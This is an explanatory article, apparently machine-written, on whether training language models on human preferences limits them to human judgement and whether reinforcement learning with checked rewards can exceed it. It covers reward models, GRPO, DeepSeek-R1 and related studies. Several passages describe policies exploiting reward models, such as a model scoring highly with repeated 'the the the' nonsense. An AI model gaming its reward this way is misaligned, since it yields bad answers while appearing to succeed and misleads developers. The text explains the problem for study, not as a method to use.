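# Does training on human preferences cap language models at human judgement, and can reinforcement learning exceed it?

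## How language models learn from preferences and from checked outcomes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train the model in stages. The longest stage, pretraining, fits the network to a very large amount of existing text. The later stages, together called post-training, change which answers the network tends to give. They differ mainly in the source of the correction, which may be an example to copy, a preference between two answers, or a check on whether the answer is right.

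Researchers disagree about how far post-training can improve a model, and the disagreement depends on details of the training methods. Some think a model trained to please human judges ends up near their level. Others think judges can train a model to surpass them, because people can often recognise work they could not have produced. A third group doubts that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives scores for them, adds any ability the model did not already have from pretraining.

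### Pretraining and imitation

In pretraining, the network processes web pages, books and code, adjusting its parameters at each position to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result, before any further tuning, is called a base model. Base models contain a lot of knowledge, but they continue text rather than answer questions. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook The RLHF Book, a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

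Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer prompts by imitation. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, but developers score only its predictions of the answer, so it learns to write replies rather than questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose method ChatGPT largely followed, used roughly 10,000 such examples, most of them written by people. The score measures only how closely the model matches the example, so a different answer that is just as good gets no credit for its quality.

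In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt $x$ and the action is usually the whole answer $y$, so the policy is the distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ from which the model samples its answers.

### Learning from comparisons

People can pick the better of two replies more easily than they can write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply. Preference tuning, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these choices to train language models. Since nobody can compare the millions of answers that a training run produces, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then use it to score new answers. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language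 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers made the reward model from the fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which outputs tokens, and training the rest to output a single number for a prompt and answer.

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of these scores. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

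$$P(A > B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores.

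Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so the less expected choice changes the parameters more. If 73 of 100 judges pick A, a score gap of about 1 fits best, whereas a gap of 3 would predict that 95 of them pick A. The score therefore predicts how people choose, on a scale with no natural zero.

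With the reward model in place, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Developers do not let it shift freely. The RLHF Book gives the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The expectation is the average reward of the policy's own answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference, normally the model before this stage. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

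A toy example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A with reward 2 and B with reward 1, and the reference model gives A 20% of the time. Multiplying each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the policy that maximises the objective. At $\beta = 1$, A's share rises from 20% to about 40%. The average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.4, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model is 0.11. At $\beta = 0.25$, A's share rises to 93%.

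The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates the judgement of the people whose choices it predicts, and a policy trained hard enough to raise its scores can produce bad answers that score well. For this reason, InstructGPT's developers penalised divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model at every token.

The mathematics does not require a human judge. When the Chinese company DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward model for R1, it used an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of responses (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept the 66,000 pairs with a large enough margin. Much of what is called human preference data now partly reflects the judgements of models.

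### Learning from checked outcomes

For some tasks, a program can check the result, such as whether a number matches the correct answer, a test passes, a proof is accepted or a game is won. A verifier is any procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, and an outcome reward is the score based on checking the result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on outcome rewards that a program checks.

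Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model can reason at any length before putting its final answer in a marked box. A few lines of code then extract the answer and compare it with 77. The model receives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code against test cases, which works even when many different programs would be correct.

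The training loop is to sample several answers to a question, check each, and raise the probability of those that did better than the group's average. DeepSeek's version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each answer $i$ an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is now the outcome reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Take a group of four answers to the prime question, of which one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

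| Final answer | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | Correct | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| 78 | Counted 1 as a prime | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 75 | Left out 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 58 | Stopped at 17 | 0 | −0.58 |

The optimiser then makes every token of the first answer more probable, with weight 1.73, and every token of the other three less probable, with weight 0.58. An answer that was off by one is penalised as much as an answer that was off by nineteen. The check covers only the final answer, so a muddled derivation that ends in 77 gets the full reward.

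The rarer correct answers are in a group, the larger the advantage each one receives. If two of the four answers had been right, each correct answer would have received +1 and each wrong one −1. With three right, each correct answer would have received only +0.58. In a group of sixteen, a lone correct answer gets +3.87. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore commonly keep only questions that the model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*.

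The full GRPO method also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. It can include the same KL penalty as preference tuning, though Lambert notes that developers usually drop the penalty for single-answer maths problems, where the reward is harder to exploit. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a separate network that predicts the expected reward and is often about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need this extra network. Both algorithms can use scores from either a reward model or a verifier.

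### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration came in January 2025, when DeepSeek applied outcome rewards directly to a base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, describes the method. The team started from DeepSeek-V3 Base and skipped supervised fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the tags properly. The team used no neural reward model for these reasoning tasks because they had found that policies learn to exploit such models in long training runs.

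The run lasted 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics problems among the reinforcement-learning data, along with programming, science and logic questions. The questions needed answers that could be checked, so the team left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness was too hard to determine. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, under 4% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the base model.

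The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. During training, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took the most common answer from repeated attempts. Both final scores are well above the average human contestant's. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers also became much longer, with more checking and backtracking, although no one had given it examples of either.

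Leaked test questions may have inflated these scores, since the base model's training text ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME. DeepSeek filtered out passages that overlapped with test questions, but concedes that paraphrases could have remained. Leakage is unlikely to account for most of the gain, however. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which the team says took place after the base model's cutoff. DeepSeek-V3, tuned from the same base by a more conventional method, scored 43.2% on the same test.

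R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and was often hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek reintroduced the other methods. It trained the model first to imitate a few thousand worked examples, then with outcome rewards, then with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and finally with outcome rewards combined with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The last round raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam, only from 78.1% to 79.8%. It raised R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two replies is better, from 62.1% to 87.6%.

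As of 2026, training on outcome rewards is standard for leading models, and Lambert calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component" of their training. Developers seldom use these rewards alone; according to Lambert, they now combine verifiers, reward models and written grading criteria, and the clean split between preference tuning and outcome rewards is mainly useful for teaching.

Humans still influence training when a verifier does the scoring. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of where rewards come from, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) locate this influence in the reference answer or test suite that accompanies each task. Preference tuning instead builds human judgements into an evaluator that developers can reuse on any answer. Self-play goes further by having the system generate its own opponents or problems and learn from the results, as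 the successors of the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against themselves.

| Training method | What the model receives | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (pretraining, supervised fine-tuning) | A text to reproduce token by token | Closeness to what people, or other models, wrote |
| Preference tuning | A number for the whole answer | A reward model that predicts the choices of human or model judges |
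| Outcome rewards | Usually pass or fail | A verifier, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker |
| Self-play | A win or a loss, or a checked result on a self-made problem | The rules of the game, or a verifier for the generated problems |

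## The case that human preferences set a ceiling

Preference tuning and outcome rewards can use the same optimiser, which pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score. Some researchers conclude that the source of the score determines how good the model can get. They argue that if the score predicts which answers people will choose, training produces answers that people choose, and an answer that is better in a way people can't see earns nothing extra. The two best-known statements of this view are a thought experiment about the board game Go and an essay by two pioneers of reinforcement learning.

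### AlphaGo with human raters

DeepMind's program AlphaGo became stronger than the best human Go players partly by playing games and learning from which ones it won. In an August 2024 post on X, *RLHF is just barely RL*, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked how the project would have gone with preference tuning instead. The Decoder summarizes the post in *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*.

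In Karpathy's version, the developers show people pairs of board positions and ask which one they like better. They collect about 100,000 of these comparisons and train a reward model to reproduce people's judgements, which he calls a "vibe check". The program then learns to play moves that lead to positions with high scores, and neither stage of training takes into account who won the game.

Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. The first is that people's preference for a position is only a proxy for winning from it, and can mislead. The second, which he thought much worse, is that the reward model is a very large network trained on a small sample of positions. It gives high scores to some bad positions outside that sample, and reinforcement learning will find them.

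The two reasons correspond to two different errors. Let $w(s)$ be the true value of a position $s$, $h(s)$ the value people would give it, and $\hat r(s)$ the reward model's score, all on the same scale. Then

$$\hat r(s) = w(s) + \underbrace{\left(h(s) - w(s)\right)}_{\text{people's error}} + \underbrace{\left(\hat r(s) - h(s)\right)}_{\text{the network's error}}.$$

Another 100,000 comparisons would shrink the network's error, at least for positions similar to the ones people compared, but they wouldn't correct people's own error because they would only measure the same misjudgement more precisely.

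Only the raters' errors tie the program to human level, since the reward model's errors could leave it far below the raters. Karpathy gives the example of a language model that starts answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores this nonsense highly. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but the policy then finds others. In his account, they therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, which limits how much preference tuning can improve a model even when the raters' judgement is excellent.

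Karpathy thought both problems affected language models. He called the reward "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" and contrasted it with actually solving problems (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Karpathy nevertheless considered preference tuning useful. An average rater will struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick a good one from several candidates, so raters contribute more by comparing answers than by writing examples. This difference in difficulty is called the generation-verification gap. A reward model good enough to detect invented facts can also train the policy to avoid them. So Karpathy did not think that preference tuning limits a model to the quality of what its raters can write.

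Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model "in an open domain, at scale", because open-ended tasks have no equivalent of winning the game. He asked how one would give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a failed software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. He ended the post by predicting that whoever solved this would have a model with "a real shot of beating humans" at open-domain problem solving. The Decoder's summary gives a weaker version of this prediction, in which such models match human problem-solving.

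The remark about scale was soon out of date. DeepSeek published R1 less than six months later, and by December 2025 Karpathy himself was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a longer extract on Willison's blog, Karpathy attributes most of that year's progress in capabilities to RLVR. He writes that models stayed about the same size, while reinforcement learning runs became much longer and used computing power that developers had meant for pretraining.

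This only partly meets the condition in his prediction. A test suite can check the translated Python code, and a program can often try an installation fix to see whether it works. His other two examples, a good summary and a funny joke, have no comparable check.

### Judging an action before its consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes a broader case than Karpathy's. It covers both the data that models imitate and the rewards they receive. Silver led the research behind AlphaGo, and Sutton, his doctoral supervisor, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning.

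They argue that imitating people can competently reproduce many human abilities but probably can't achieve superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. Developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality text that could improve a strong model. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from existing text.

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert judges a system's proposal before anyone has acted on it. They say that relying on this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates. They want grounded rewards instead, which are signals from the environment after the system has acted.

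| Task | Human prejudgement | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | An expert's opinion of the advice | The user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity |
| Language teaching | An expert's opinion of the lesson | The student's exam results |
| A stronger material | A scientist's opinion of the proposed experiment | Tensile strength in a materials simulator |
| A cake recipe | An expert's opinion of the recipe | Whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty |

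Grounded rewards can come from people as well as from automatic scores. A person who reports how a cake tasted provides one, because they are part of the environment and are reporting a consequence. Preference tuning could in principle move closer to this, for example by asking users a month later whether the advice helped. Silver and Sutton also sketch a way for users to steer which signals a system pursues.

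Raters can't reward an idea whose value they don't see, so preference tuning can make a model less likely to use it. Suppose a model can give two answers to a research question, one conventional and one that rests on a better idea. Most raters don't see the point of the idea, and 70% of them choose the conventional answer. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of the conventional answer. If the model starts out giving the better answer 20% of the time, the standard objective with $\beta = 1$ reduces its share to about 10%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training optimises harder against the same judgements and the share falls below 1%.

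Now suppose someone tries both answers, and the reward is 1 for the one that works and 0 for the other. The better answer then scores 1 point higher, so its share rises to 93% at $\beta = 0.25$, as answer A's did in the earlier toy example.

The example depends on most raters preferring the worse answer. If they split evenly, the score gap is zero and the better answer stays at 20%. If 55% of them favour the better answer, perhaps without being able to explain why, preference tuning makes it more common.

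It is less clear how Silver and Sutton would classify the outcome rewards now standard for mathematics. They quote DeepSeek's work approvingly as a case of self-generated data replacing expert data, but they also warn that a model trained to match answers determined by human experts may inherit the experts' mistakes. An outcome reward is independent of human judgement only to the extent that the check behind it is. It doesn't matter who wrote the answer key for the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77. But if the accepted answer to a medical question is wrong, an automatic check against it would reward the error every time.

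Their clearest example involving a checker is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that accepts or rejects each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

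Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to launch Ineffable Intelligence in London (Fortune, 2026). In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Three of the six people it later hired as cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. The British government's Sovereign AI fund also invested, and describes the company's aim as systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data" (Sovereign AI, 2026).

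Silver wants to build what he calls a superlearner, a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of his investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia, sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They describe an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

Dropping pretraining altogether goes well beyond the argument about rewards. A model could learn from everything people have written and then train on grounded rewards without being limited by raters' judgement. AlphaProof used 100,000 human proofs, and the 2025 essay describes building on existing foundations. Dropping pretraining makes sense only if human text also restricts what a system will later try.

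Silver and Sutton argue that training on human reasoning can confine a system to the ideas of its time. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each view by testing it against the world. DeepSeek had a similar, smaller-scale worry when it skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero. But the history doesn't clearly favour starting without human knowledge. The physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had studied it first, and they knew where it failed because they could calculate what it predicted.

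Ineffable hasn't yet supplied evidence either way. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had no product when it chose Google Cloud as its main supplier of computing power in June (Google Cloud, 2026). The funding shows how seriously investors take the idea, but little about whether it works.

Sutton announced Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. Both had been working at Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The lab's long-term goal is to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as it runs, using about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

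Sutton's objection extends beyond human raters. His and Javed's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always an approximation, which the agent must keep correcting. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". By this standard, a model trained on outcome rewards and then frozen also falls short, because it stops learning when people start using it. The hypothesis is also in tension with building an artificial world for teaching, so the two companies may disagree about where experience should come from.

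Sutton told reporters in Shanghai that month that he was somewhat disappointed by the past eight years. AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaZero, had shown the potential of learning from simulated experience, he said, but the industry had then turned to human data (Jin Yezi, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). His alternative is a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge", in which the agent sets itself subproblems and learns a skill for solving each one. Sutton conceded that nobody can build it yet and that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even twenty years (Hu Hanyan, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*).

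### The premises, and four meanings of "human level"

Without the companies' further claims, the case against preference tuning comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Preference tuning moves a policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly.
2. At best, the reward model's scores reproduce what raters prefer.
3. Raters compare answers before anyone has seen the consequences.
4. On some tasks there are better answers whose advantage raters cannot see at that point.
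5. Preference tuning therefore doesn't make those answers more common, and makes them rarer if raters lean the wrong way.
6. Imitation doesn't supply the missing answers, because existing text contains only what people already know.
7. So a model trained only by imitation and preference tuning stays at or below human level, and going further takes rewards that don't depend on raters' opinions.

The first two premises follow from how the method works. The third describes common practice, which developers can change by letting raters run the code or look up the facts. The fourth is surely true of some tasks, though it is unclear how many. The fifth follows from the first four. The sixth is the most doubtful, because a model may combine what different people know into something none of them had worked out.

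Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "human level" means, and people use the phrase in at least four senses. The differences are easy to see in Go if the raters in Karpathy's thought experiment are amateur players.

| Meaning of "human level" | What it would be in Go | Premises that support a ceiling there |
|---|---|---|
| What the raters can write | The moves these amateurs would play | None, except where the model only imitates the raters' own examples |
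| What the raters can recognise | The positions they would correctly pick as better when shown a pair | 1 to 5 |
| What the best expert can do | The play of the world champion | None, unless the champion does the rating |
| What humanity knows | Every opening, pattern and game that players have recorded | 6 |

Karpathy's example of a poem about paperclips shows that models aren't limited to what raters can write. Under premises 1 and 2, the model learns the raters' judgements, whoever the raters are and however good their judgement is. Premises 3 and 4 describe where that judgement fails, so the four premises imply that the model is limited to what raters can recognise. Silver and Sutton make the same claim when they mention strategies that the rater underappreciates.

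Elsewhere in the essay, they make a different claim, that preference tuning and related methods have imposed a ceiling under which "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That ceiling doesn't follow from the limits of what raters can recognise. Raters can miss things that humanity already knows, as when a hired rater marks down a correct answer that any specialist would have accepted. They can also recognise correct answers that nobody knew before. For example, a mathematician can check a new proof and, if it is correct, reward it.

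The argument for a ceiling at what humanity knows depends on premise 6, which is about imitation and has little to do with preferences. It also requires showing that a model can't get from known facts to new ones during preference tuning, even if raters pick out the successful attempts.

The essay closes by predicting that experience will give systems abilities in many domains "that surpass those possessed by any human". This sets another standard, that of the best human expert, and a model might meet it without any grounded rewards. A model that knew as much law as a good lawyer and as much medicine as a good doctor would have a range that no single person has, even if everything it knew could be found in a library. The standard is harder to meet within one field, where it matters who rates the model's outputs. In a game, amateurs may be unable to tell a champion's best moves from merely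 good ones, while a panel of champions might recognise moves that none of them would have thought of.

The premises therefore best support a ceiling at the quality raters can recognise when comparing answers. That ceiling could be slightly or far above the quality of the raters' own work, depending on how much easier they find it to judge an answer than to produce one.

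## The case that a judge can train a model to surpass the judge

Preference training could make a model's work better than its raters' own in three ways, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Training can select the best of many attempts, it can average out individual raters' mistakes, and it can draw on knowledge the model already has, so that the model learns more than the labels contain.

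### Selecting the best of many attempts

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, given a map of 50 towns joined by roads, anyone can trace a proposed round trip to check that it visits every town exactly once, but nobody knows a method that finds such a trip efficiently on every large map. Summaries and Karpathy's paperclip poems can't be checked exactly, but readers can often pick out a good one. This generation-verification gap lets a judge improve a model that already writes as well as the judge does.

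The simplest way to use the gap is best-of-n, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of the model's answers follows a normal curve, and so do the judge's scores, which have a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$ with true quality. Measure both in standard deviations from the model's average. An answer that the judge scores at $s$ then has an expected quality of only $0.6s$, because part of any high score is the judge's error. The expected gain in quality is therefore

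$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \mathbb{E}\left[\max(s_1, \dots, s_n)\right].$$

With 16 answers, the highest score averages 1.77, so the gain is 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations.

| Answers sampled | Average top score | Average quality of the chosen answer | Where that falls among the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 73rd percentile |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 86th percentile |
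| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 93rd percentile |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 97th percentile |

The formula doesn't include the judge's own writing ability. A judge doesn't need to be exceptional to reach a correlation of 0.6, which corresponds to picking the better of two random answers about 70% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the people hired to compare summaries agreed with the researchers on 73% of comparisons in the final evaluations. If the researchers' choices are a fair guide to quality, a correlation of 0.6 is realistic.

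The further the model starts below the judge, the more attempts it needs before the chosen answer beats the judge's own work. If the judge's work is one standard deviation better than the model's average, 16 attempts are enough, but with a gap of two standard deviations the model needs more than 1,000.

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but developers can train the model on the winners and repeat the process. If the model learned to reproduce the winners of a best-of-16 round exactly, a second round would equal choosing the best of 256 original answers, and the gain would rise from 1.06 to about 1.70. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Under the standard objective, the average score rises by $1/\beta$ standard deviations and the average quality by $0.6/\beta$, so $\beta = 0.5$ gives a gain of 1.2.

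This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and that the judge is as reliable about the best answers as about ordinary ones. The second assumption is less safe, because a search for high scores also finds answers the judge overrates, as Karpathy warned of reward models. The judge also can't pick a good answer if the model never writes one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed their method of learning from comparisons for tasks where people can "recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". In one example, a simulated one-legged robot had to do backflips. It is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, and a person would struggle to demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better clip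 in each pair. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained systems to play seven Atari games without access to the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each game, then compared about 5,500 pairs of short clips per game, taking three to five seconds on each pair. Most of the systems learned to play, with mixed results. The Q\*bert system never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The system for Enduro, a racing game, did better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score. That algorithm seldom received a reward because it seldom passed another car by chance, while the contractors gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead.

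The contractors only had to recognise progress within a couple of seconds of play. Reinforcement learning tried out long sequences of moves and added up the predicted rewards. A judge can therefore train a model in a skill the judge lacks, provided the skill breaks down into pieces the judge can assess.

### Summaries that people prefer to human ones

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to text. They first fine-tuned models to imitate the short summaries that users of the forum site Reddit had added to their own posts, and then applied preference tuning. Labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate, the figure was 43%.

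A tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Its summaries were longer than the human ones, which may have helped, but labellers preferred them about 65% of the time even after a correction for length. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google later got a larger margin on the same kind of post. A footnote in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) reports that people preferred their tuned model's summaries to the human ones 80% of the time, or 79% when a language model rather than people had supplied the training comparisons.

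The human summaries are a modest standard, however. Reddit users write them quickly at the end of a post, and labellers gave full marks for overall quality to only 23% of them, compared with 45% of the larger tuned model's summaries. Professional text can be a poor benchmark too. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on a standard set of news articles, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

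In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), by contrast, evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones only 35% of the time. The figure was 51% for the paper's own model, which rewrote its drafts in response to written criticism and was then trained on the best rewrites. A model tuned to follow instructions in general may lose to human writers at a task where a model tuned for that task would beat them.

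Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) argues that the best annotators' writing limits a model trained on their examples, and it credits preference tuning for the cases where models write better than annotators. This is the researchers' interpretation of their experience.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) gave a further reason why a model might learn more from judgements than from examples. Examples only show it right answers, but when its own answers are scored, it can also learn which ones are wrong. Goldberg applied this to factual questions, following a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Developers don't know which facts a model has learned, so they may train it to imitate correct answers based on facts it hasn't learned, which teaches it to make things up. If they score the model's own answers instead, made-up answers tend to score lower.

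All these comparisons with human writing rely on human judges, which is a weakness. Labellers' choices trained Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, and labellers also judged the finished summaries. Any taste they shared, such as a liking for detail, would have made them more likely to prefer the model's summaries. Their agreement with the researchers is some protection against this, but the researchers may have had the same tastes.

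The objection matters less for claims about summaries. Summaries exist for people to read, so if readers prefer the model's summary for reasons they would stand by, the model has written a better one. But human judges can't show that a model has gone beyond what people can recognise, because they would have to recognise it themselves. Showing that requires a score the judges don't control.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained systems first to imitate an expert game tester and then on comparisons of short clips. By the games' own scores, the systems beat human performance at Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not have achieved.

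Even this result is weaker evidence about human judges than it seems, because most of the comparisons came from a program that looked up which clip had earned more points. On Pong, human labels worked clearly worse than the program's. On Enduro, the systems were superhuman in every condition, but the researchers note that the expert was relatively poor at that game. The human judges also tried to help by favouring clips in which the system seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this sometimes trapped it in repetitive, useless behaviour.

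### Why a judge's rule can be easier to learn than good writing

The generation-verification gap may also explain something odd about preference tuning. Developers can use a set of comparisons in two ways. They can adjust the policy directly to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, as the popular method direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Or they can take the usual route of training a reward model on the comparisons and using it to score new answers from the policy. The second route looks wasteful, because neither the reward model nor the new answers add any information about people's preferences to what the comparisons already contain.

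*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the policy and the reward model can express the same set of judgements. In practice the longer route usually produces a better policy, and the paper investigates why.

The researchers compared the two routes on Reddit summaries, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both. On the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. The longer route did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them. Having the policy summarise nearly three times as many posts made almost no difference, which counts against extra practice as the explanation.

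Their explanation is that the rule for judging an answer is often simpler than the rule for writing one, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. In their maze example, a system can learn what counts as success just by seeing that reaching the exit without crossing a wall beats everything else, but to learn the route directly from examples, it has to see which way to turn at every junction. Preference tuning with a separate reward model learns the simple rule from people, then uses computation to work out what the rule implies for every sentence the policy writes. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the policy.

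The explanation makes a prediction, that the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They cut the task down to two-word summaries, which leaves so little to write that producing a good answer is about as simple as judging one. The longer route's advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most.
- They replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human summary. A network that could score this accurately would have to know the human summary, and could then simply write it out. The longer route had no advantage.

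Both results fit the prediction, which could easily have been wrong. But GPT-4o, not a person, judged the ordinary and two-word summaries, and both experiments changed other things about the task besides how hard it was to judge. They also tested which route makes better use of the same comparisons, and neither measured the resulting model against the people who made those comparisons.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the explanation. A policy trained by DPO can also act as a judge, because its probabilities imply a score for each answer:

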